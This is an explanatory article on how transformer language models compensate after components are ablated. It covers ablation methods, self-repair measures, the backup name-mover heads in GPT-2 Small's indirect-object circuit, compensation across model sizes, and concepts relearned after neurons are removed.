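# Where functions move inside transformers after components are ablated

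## What ablation removes and how a function can survive it

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and measuring how the output changes. As in a lesion study in neuroscience, if the network stops doing something once a part is gone, the part was probably involved in doing it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, rely on ablation heavily. In transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, the result is often puzzling because a behaviour can persist after a part that plainly contributes to it is disabled.

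After a component is ablated, other parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss within the same computation, without any change to their weights (the numbers that training sets). Sometimes the behaviour disappears, then returns elsewhere in the network after further training. Either outcome makes it harder to learn what a component does. It is a bigger problem for safety measures that act on one part of a model, such as freezing the layers responsible for refusing harmful requests or erasing dangerous knowledge from chosen weights. Those measures depend on the function staying where researchers found it.

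### From tokens to logits

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Inside the model, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only the token at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. These heads run in parallel,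 and each adds its own output to the stream. The MLP part works on each position separately, through thousands of simple units called neurons. A head, a whole MLP layer and a single neuron are all components, because the output of each is one term in a running sum.

After the last layer, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into logits. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Leaving out constant terms:

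logit of token t = (w·c₀ + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / σ

Here c₀ is the original token vector, c₁ to cₙ are the component outputs, w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of t, and σ is the size that normalization divides by. The formula is exact, but *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit is linear in the component outputs only while σ stays constant. Removing a component usually changes σ as well, and this change is one source of compensation.

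In some transformers, layers tend to partly cancel what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers in seven families of open models and found this pattern in five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). In those five, the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart show no such opposition. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. So even in an intact model, part of what a component writes may be gone one layer later. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack the pattern, which matters because much of the classic work on ablation used GPT-2.

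### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model normally up to that point, replaces the component's output, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Li and Janson (2024) formally define the common replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces A(x), where A(x) is the component's output on input x, with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over many inputs. Resample ablation uses A(x′), the output on a randomly drawn input x′. In a popular variant, the researcher instead chooses an x′ similar to x, such as the same sentence with different names, so that the swap removes only the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

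The choice of replacement value strongly affects how much damage an ablation does. Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later components needed. Spoofing is the insertion of wrong information, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or may clash with the rest of the residual stream and produce a state that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that hurts the model least. On GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, this "optimal" ablation did far less damage than the usual methods. For the median component, its loss was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. A gap this large implies that most of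 the harm in an ordinary ablation experiment comes from the replacement value, although some gap was certain because the optimal value is chosen to minimize the loss. This complicates the study of compensation, because a later head that changes its output after an ablation may be responding to the false input and not to the absence of the true one.

Zero is the most arbitrary replacement, because nothing makes it a neutral value for a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, illustrate this with pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single attribute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past the midpoint and beyond even its value on the false statement. On their proposed scale, the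 intact value is +1, the midpoint is 0 and the value on the paired statement is −1, so zeroing this neuron is a dose of −2. Zeroing a different neuron, or the same neuron on a different pair of statements, would give a different dose.

Resampling avoids impossible values by taking replacements from real inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) favors it because zeros and averages can take the model too far from any state it would actually reach.

 

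The replacements that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends have the drawback of removing less, because whatever x and x′ have in common survives the swap. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows this in a tiny transformer whose correct wiring is known in advance. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. That connection is an essential part of the circuit (the set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour) under zero ablation, but it drops out under resampling because position is the same in both inputs. The choice of ablation method can also change a study's findings. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), an apparent specialization of circuits was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, not significant in any under mean ablation, and absent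 under zero ablation.

Whole attention heads and MLP layers tend to serve many functions at once, so ablating them rarely removes just one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models, then ablated them. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets for other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a different selection method. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their task. These conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation.

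### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A simple measure of how much a component contributes to a prediction is its own term in the sum for the logit, w·cᵢ/σ. This term is the component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. To measure the total effect, researchers ablate the component, let every later component respond, and record how far the logit moves.

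A component's direct and total effects can differ widely. An early head may add almost nothing toward any particular answer yet supply information that many later heads use, so its direct effect is near zero and its total effect is large. In most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected for a component with a substantial direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components. Compensation by later attention layers, which they named the Hydra effect, helped explain the result.

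Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the discrepancy into a measure:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect)

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. They ablate by resampling, so the head's new output comes from unrelated text and contributes roughly nothing to this token. Its direct effect has changed by −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If the logit instead falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the lost contribution.

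The 0.3 is what remains after subtracting the ablated head's own change from the total change in the logit, so it includes the changes in all the other terms and any change in σ. In this made-up case, it could come from a later head whose direct effect rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and an MLP layer whose direct effect goes from −0.2 to −0.1. The formula counts both changes, even though the head does more than before while the MLP layer only opposes the answer less.

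Self-repair can be negative. If the logit in the example fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than repair, since later components work worse when they lose an input they relied on. If the logit rose by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head originally contributed. For a head that pushes against the correct token, successful repair is negative because the later components restore that push.

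Breakage and repair can also occur together, and the formula measures only their net effect. A value near zero might mean that nothing responded, or that one later head compensated while another failed. The measure is least informative for early components, which have little direct effect to repair. Reading contributions directly from the logits becomes less reliable farther from the output, and Ahmad and colleagues suspect this is why every compensating component found before their work is in a late layer.

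### Copies that were active all along

Long before anyone measured self-repair, researchers knew that networks with residual connections tolerate damage. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any layer of VGG, a conventional network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. Veit and his colleagues reasoned that a signal can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

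Transformers can also lose many components with little effect. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed the heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in half of those cases quality improved. They could prune about 20% of all heads from that model, and 40% from the language model BERT, before performance noticeably suffered. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in more recent language models, which kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

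Results like these record only the final score, which can stay high for several reasons. The removed part may have been idle, another part may have changed in response to the ablation, or a second part may have been doing the same job all along (redundancy). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates redundancy with a circuit in which component C is active if A or B is. If only A is ablated, B still activates C and the output doesn't change, so neither A nor B looks important when tested alone.

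Redundancy produces different measurements from self-repair. In the A-or-B circuit, no surviving component changes its output. The formula also gives zero, because A acts only through C and so has no direct effect on the logit, and removing A leaves the logit unchanged. The contributions of redundant components can also add together. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and that answer leads the next one by 0.8. Removing one head lowers the logit by the full 0.5, but the right answer remains the model's top choice. Since the top choice can stay the same without any self-repair, the logit is a better guide to whether self-repair occurred.

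A component can have a small total effect because its contribution never reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model whose output is x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's response. If f is always −x, the later component cancels the earlier one's contribution, and the output is zero with or without the ablation. If f is zero while x is intact and takes x's usual value when x is ablated, the output keeps that value. Measuring only the output would show no change in either case.

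### Downstream compensation and relocation by retraining

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, the calculation that runs in one direction from input to logits. A component can respond to an ablation only if its input depends, directly or through other components, on the output that the researcher replaced. This rules out earlier layers, which have already run, and other heads in the same layer, which read the stream before the ablated head adds to it. It also rules out components at earlier positions in the text, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and the positions before it.

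When an attention head is ablated, the MLP in the same layer can respond if it runs after attention, as it does in most models. In the Pythia models, a family built for research, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP cannot respond. If the ablated head is in Pythia's last layer, no other head or MLP is downstream, and only the final normalization can respond.

Components downstream of an ablation can compensate for it, but being downstream doesn't make this likely. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time on ten mathematics problems and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had only a weak influence on the layers after it. This result need not contradict the reports of self-repair late in the network, because a change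 that is small relative to a layer's whole output can still be large along the one direction that affects the correct token.

A function can move to a layer before the damage only if the model is trained further. Training sends an error signal backwards from the output and adjusts the weights in every layer that is free to change, including those before the damage. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to recognize names in text, zeroed the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names, and trained the models again. The concept came back largely in earlier layers than before. When they removed the same number of neurons at random, the later layers gained instead.

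"Relocation" can refer to compensation with fixed weights or to relearning through retraining. With fixed weights, restoring the ablated component restores the original computation exactly, because the compensation lasts only as long as the ablation. Retraining changes the weights, so the function may stay in its new place even if someone restores the old component. If a developer freezes some layers during retraining, the function can only move to the weights that are still free to change.

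## Backup heads in the circuit that completes a sentence with a name

The best-documented case of self-repair comes from a simple task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", most readers expect "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts this word. They measured its performance by the name margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

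### Heads that write the name and heads that oppose it

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that together carry out something close to this procedure. Some of the earlier heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 move this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from John.

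Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, perform the final step. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) At the last position, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and add a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

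Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. In the intact model, the name movers have a larger effect, so the model still predicts "Mary".

The researchers found these five heads by path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach the logits only along paths that avoid other attention heads. This isolates the head's direct effect, although later MLP layers can still process the change.

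Most groups contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, the negative heads opposed the right name less than before, and several heads that had contributed little now contributed the most. They called eight of these heads backup name movers.

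Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight backup name movers "arbitrarily", by taking heads that passed a 2% effect threshold and were not in the other groups. Only four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers in what they attend to and what they write. Two others copy both names about equally, and the last two attend mainly to John.

Another problem is that heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third, so their outputs cannot change when the name movers are ablated. Their measured contributions can change only because of later MLP layers or the final normalization. At most six of the eight backup heads can therefore change their outputs.

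Studying only the intact model would not have revealed the backup heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's. The margin of the circuit with those heads differed from the full model's by 0.46.

### Measuring the hand-off

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the contributions shift. It used zero ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues used a form of mean ablation, and it took all its prompts from one sentence template, on which the intact model's margin is 2.57. The table gives each head group's direct effect on the margin.

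| | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Name margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The group figures do not add up exactly to the margin, because MLP layers and other terms also contribute a little.)

The margin dropped to 2.29 after the ablation, whereas it would have dropped to about 0.05 if nothing had responded. The formula for self-repair gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of the lost contribution.

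The backups roughly tripled their contribution, but the other 133 heads changed by slightly more, so a simple transfer from name movers to backups accounts for only about half of the change among the surviving heads. As a group, those 133 heads went from opposing the right name to supporting it. They include the two negative heads, which matter a lot here.

No single head took over. Head 10.6, one of the four that resemble name movers, rose from 0.07 to 0.21. That gain of 0.14 is typical for a member, at about an eighth of the whole group's gain. In the intact model, it already attended to the right name with a probability of 0.29.

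The response is gradual. As Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then all three name movers, the average size of the backups' outputs rose by 3%, 8% and 15%. They also scaled the name movers down in steps without removing them:

| Reduction in name-mover output | Name margin | Size of backup outputs, relative to intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
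| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 |

The backups' response grows nearly in proportion to the reduction, with no threshold at which they switch on. Even a mild 25% reduction produces about a quarter of the effect, which makes the response less likely to be only an artifact of the extreme state that zero ablation creates. It also fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that such heads are counterweights, which respond in proportion to an upstream signal even without ablation.

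The backups' contribution could rise without helping to keep the behaviour going, so Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers and freezing the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to roughly 1.72. (The backups' contribution in the intact model is also 0.57, by coincidence.) The backups' response therefore helps preserve the margin, but 1.72 is still far above 0.05, and about three quarters of the self-repair remained without it.

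The loss from freezing is also only half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained. Part of that gain may have come from the final normalization, which still rescales a frozen output, and later heads may have compensated for the freezing. The original list of eight is incomplete. Gong and colleagues chose a different set of eight by how much more each head matters once the name movers are gone. Freezing that set caused a loss of 0.90, and only four of its heads were on the original list.

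Ablating the groups separately and then together shows how much self-repair hides from ordinary tests:

| Heads ablated | Sum of losses, one head at a time | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate tests predict, because in each separate test the other ten heads remain and can make up for the loss. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that the name movers together contribute 0.30, when they directly contribute 2.52. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the margin remains and the model still completes 71% of the prompts correctly.

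### How later heads respond to a missing name

No component has to register that a head has failed. The explanation lies in how a head decides where to attend. At the last position it forms a query from the residual stream and compares it with a key from each earlier position. Leaving normalization aside, the score for a position is

s = qᵀWk

where q is the residual stream at the last position, k is the stream at the earlier position, and W is a matrix that training has fixed. Because q is a sum of component outputs, s is a sum too, and one of its terms comes from each name mover. Whatever a name mover writes can therefore raise or lower a later head's attention to "Mary". Ablating the name mover removes that term, and the later head's attention shifts.

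For the negative heads, the term is positive. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly acts against predictions that merely repeat a word from the text, which they call copy suppression. In their example, the text is "All's fair in love and", and earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

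The head's weights support this account. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to it more strongly than to any other. In 84.70% of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

Copy suppression also affects both right and wrong answers. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher examined heads that favour facts a model has learned over contradictory statements in its input. These heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them can inhibit correct facts too.

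In the sentence about the store, the correct answer, "Mary", already appears in the text, so the negative heads suppress the name movers' prediction of it. When the name movers are ablated, the negative heads have much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from a sentence about other people. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

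To measure how much of the self-repair this explains, they compared each later head's direct effect on the margin before the ablation (x) with its direct effect afterwards (y). A head's share is its own change divided by the total change:

share = (y − x) / Σ(y − x)

The two negative heads account for 39% of the change across later heads, rather than of the name movers' original contribution. This is broadly in line with Gong and colleagues' finding that heads outside the backup group provided about half of the change.

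If a negative head stopped suppressing names entirely, its contribution would only rise to zero. But Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 began to favour the right name, so it must have been suppressing the wrong name more than the right one. The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the repeated word is still a strong prediction at layer 11, and head 11.10 suppresses it more.

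The name movers' contribution to the backup heads' attention scores is negative, so backup heads attend less to a name that a name mover has already copied. McDougall and colleagues worked this out from the weights, using 141 first names. For each name, they calculated how a name mover's copying of it would change a later head's attention to each of the 141. The copied name ranked near the top in negative heads and near the bottom in backup heads. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy the name more strongly.

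This doesn't show what the backups respond to. The obvious candidate is the growing prediction of "Mary". A name mover's output has one part along the unembedding direction for "Mary", which is the direction in the residual stream that raises that name's logit, and another part perpendicular to it. If the backups responded to the prediction, the first part should control them.

The backup heads mostly do not depend on the part of the query change that lies along the unembedding direction. When McDougall and colleagues removed that part from the change that ablation makes to the later heads' queries, most backup heads contributed about as much to the margin as before. In a second experiment, they added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the queries. The negative heads attended more and more to "Mary", even when only the part along the unembedding direction was added. That part alone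 did not produce the expected steady decrease in the backup heads' attention to "Mary".

The signal that suppresses the backup heads must therefore be mostly in the perpendicular part, and McDougall and colleagues could not say what it represents. The negative heads are also not fully explained, because the perpendicular part contributes slightly more than the unembedding direction to head 10.7's preference for "Mary" over "John".

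### Whether "backup" is the right name

Calling a head a backup implies that it exists to cover for a failure. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might produce such heads. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training favors models that still work when parts are missing. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the same family. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for these effects, though it may strengthen them.

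The negative heads could plausibly be useful even in an undamaged model. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, most heads make GPT-2 Small more overconfident, while head 10.7 makes it less overconfident. Training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a head that reduces overconfidence could help. McDougall and colleagues present this as one theory among several and caution that the effect on confidence may be incidental.

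The backup heads also move names in undamaged models. Rushing and Nanda saw instances of this when they ran GPT-2 Small on more general text. In another test, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, which amounts to zeroing every component in between, and the backup heads began to move names. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same cue, and in Wang and colleagues' sentences the name movers usually act on it first.

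Rushing and Nanda relate this to the broader iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many heads can perform the same function. The first head to detect the cue performs it and writes a signal that it is done, and later heads then contribute less. Some heads do respond this way to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium back into that head's input, its direct effect fell.

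The order of the heads fits this idea only partly. Head 10.0, a name mover, is in the same layer as four of the backups, and two other backups are in layer 9, before it. Rushing and Nanda note that some other kinds of head, including those that continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to be self-repaired at all. They don't report how often the backups move names in ordinary text, so it is unclear how much of the backups' normal work consists of moving names.

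Even on the original task, the "backup" heads are partly active before any ablation. In Gong and colleagues' intact model, the eight heads supply 0.57 of the 2.57 margin, and they attend to the right name with an average probability of 0.19, against 0.03 for other heads. The label describes what a head does on one kind of sentence after one particular ablation, and the same head may be one of those that normally do the task on a different sentence.

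## How much later layers compensate, across models and ordinary text

The name-completion circuit produces one behaviour in one small model. Researchers have since measured compensation in larger models, on factual questions and on ordinary text. They have found it in many settings, but the amount varies too much to summarise with a single percentage.

### Ablating whole layers during factual recall

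McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 32 layers, 7 billion parameters, and the same architecture as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts, each a factual statement from the Counterfact dataset with the final fact left off. In one, the model has to name the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

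They then ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn by resampling from other prompts in the collection. A single replacement gives noisy results, so they averaged over 15. They recorded the direct effect of every layer before and after each ablation. When they ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

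The compensatory effect adds up these changes:

compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

McGrath and his colleagues measure the compensatory effect by adding up the changes in what each attention and MLP layer downstream of the ablation contributes to the logit, so their measure has no separate term for the final normalization. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the logit. After its ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a later MLP layer's from −0.5 to −0.2. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair formula would give the same answer here by subtraction.

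For each ablated attention layer, a plot shows the compensatory effect against the layer's original direct effect, with one point per prompt. The slope of a straight line fitted to these points estimates what fraction of the loss the later layers restore. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The slope was below one for every ablated layer past layer 13, so the repair was incomplete on average.

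The points lay closest to the line at layer 23, where the fit explained 92% of the variance. The size of the response at that layer was therefore highly predictable from the size of the loss, but the 92% is not the share of the loss that was restored. The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few later components that could respond.

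The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. Attention played a considerably larger part after ablations in earlier layers. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that opposed the token less than before (anti-erasure). The most regular compensation in the study therefore differs from the kind the Hydra effect is named for, in which some heads contribute more after others are removed.

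These results cover only the ablation of whole layers on well-known facts. A restored logit also doesn't mean that later layers restored everything the ablated layer supplied. McGrath and his colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 also replaced information that other layers might have used.

### Whether dropout is the cause

Like the Pythia models, the 7-billion-parameter model compensates even though it was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random during training. Neither method is therefore necessary for compensation, but dropout could still strengthen it, and Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produces backup heads. Comparing this model with GPT-2 can't settle whether dropout has that effect, because the two also differ in size and training data.

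In an informal online exchange preserved in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Arora suggested that dropout was responsible for backup heads. Arthur Conmy replied with a test on GPT-Neo. Conmy's impression was that models trained without dropout still compensate, "just to a lesser extent". On random sequences that repeat, four heads in layer 6 attended to the token needed to continue the repetition. Ablating head 6.1 made predictions worse, while ablating any of the other three made them better. But once 6.1 was ablated, ablating the other three made predictions worse. All four heads are in the same layer, so the three could not have changed their outputs in response to the loss of 6.1. Conmy guessed that the rest of the model used those outputs differently.

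However, Patrawala and colleagues found no corrections between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout may be the reason, because Phi-3 applies it after its attention and MLP parts, much as GPT-2 does. If they are right, dropout discourages at least one way in which later layers respond to earlier ones.

It is hard to see why training without dropout would produce compensation. Nobody ablates layers in normal use, so McGrath and his colleagues point out that the capacity looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that weight updates sometimes damage components during training, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that tolerate the loss. They did not test the idea, and they mention superposition, in which many features share the same space, as another possible explanation.

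Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) offer a newer explanation, based on the training data, in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*. A text usually contains several clues to the same topic, and they argue that a model learns separate units to detect them. Because these units support the same conclusion, each adds less when the others are present and more when one is missing.

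To test this, they trained one model on sentences from a grammar with nested structure and another on n-gram data, in which each token depends only on the few tokens before it. The Hydra effect appeared in the grammar model and in OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language, but not in the n-gram model. This is good evidence that the data matters. However, the n-gram model also failed to develop other common mechanisms, such as heads that continue a repeated sequence, so it may have had less to repair. Their theorem also implies too much compensation. Under its assumptions, removing one of the units leaves the average support for the correct token at least as high as before, whereas the slopes McGrath and his colleagues measured mean that ablation usually lowers it.

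### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads, which are smaller components than whole layers. They measured the effect on the correct next token in The Pile, a large collection of text that is more varied than factual prompts. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for others, including Llama-7B.

In Pythia-1B, comparing each head's average direct effect with the average change in the logit over all million tokens showed that many heads fell between no repair and complete repair. Some of these were in the last layer, where only the final normalization can compensate. Results in the other models were broadly similar, with self-repair common in the later layers but varying widely between heads in the same layer.

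For most of their measurements, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which a head had its highest direct effect. A head typically matters for few tokens. For example, a head that copies names has little effect in the middle of a mathematical formula. An average over all text would therefore consist mostly of cases where there was nothing to repair.

Small direct effects also distort percentages. Suppose changing a head's output happens to raise the logit by 0.1 through later layers. That is 10% self-repair if the head's direct effect was 1.0, but 1,000% if it was 0.01. A few tokens with small direct effects can therefore dominate an average, as Rushing and Nanda found when they tried to express repair as a share of the direct effect. Capping each percentage between 0 and 100 removes the extreme values but makes the average ambiguous, because 30% could mean 30% repair on every token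 or full repair on 30% of them.

The 2% rule is limited because it describes a head only on the tokens where the head is most active. Other components are likely to predict those tokens too, so repair might be different on tokens that the head predicts alone.

Even for a single head, repair varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the change in the logit. This is more surprising for 20.14, which often has a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may almost completely compensate for its loss.

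Rushing and Nanda expected that ablating single heads might give cleaner results than ablating layers, but it didn't. They conclude that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false, and that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues disagree about the mechanism. They think the response is a fixed proportion of the lost signal, but would look erratic because an ordinary ablation removes a different amount of signal on each prompt. Their evidence comes from true-or-false judgements and the name task, so it doesn't yet show how much of the variation on ordinary text is due to these differences in lost signal.

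Ablation can still help researchers find circuits when repair is incomplete. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that shows only a third of a component's importance may still be enough to identify it. Rushing and Nanda warn that components near the cut-off can be wrongly included or excluded, particularly when some heads are repaired much more than others.

### Model size and other architectures

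Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether larger models repair more. They tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on the name task. In each model, they ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the most important. The top ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the researchers compared the models at the point where the ablated heads' direct contributions to the name margin had totaled 0.5.

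| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the name margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model slightly overcorrected, while the largest restored only about a quarter of the loss. Part of the difference arises because the small model has more suppression to release. The other attention heads also respond less in large models. In a separate test with a loss of about 0.8, they restored roughly 80% of what released suppression left unrepaired at 410 million parameters, but only 9% at 12 billion. The unrepaired amount was similar from 1 billion parameters upward, so having less to repair does not explain the weaker response in the larger models. Meta's OPT models showed the same overall trend.

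This trend can't be extended to all models or tasks. In Pythia-6.9B, the other heads compensated for only about a tenth of the loss that remained after released suppression, while McGrath and his colleagues found 70% repair in a model of nearly the same size. His team removed whole layers, used factual prompts and counted the MLP response, and any of these could explain the difference. Still, the Pythia result is evidence against assuming that bigger models compensate better for lost parts.

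All these measurements depend on direct effects, so they reveal little about early layers. Patrawala and his colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the directions in which adjacent layers write. When they completely removed one layer's contribution, the next layer stopped opposing it and instead wrote in the same direction, partly replacing it. The change was strongest in the earlier layers.

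They urge caution about this result because removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the replacement may be unrelated to the usual corrections. Writing in a similar direction also doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation by later layers depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the change to its output. The paper compared ablation with controls that changed a block's output by the same amount but had no relation to what the block had computed. It tested an image model that combines attention with another type of layer, so language models would need the same test.

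Later layers also repair damage in transformers for tabular data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that skipping a layer sometimes sharply worsened the prediction read out just after it, and that later layers then reversed the drop. In one model, TabPFN(2.5), predictions typically did not recover from damage to the early layers, even though the most layers remained to repair it.

### Models that run the same layers again

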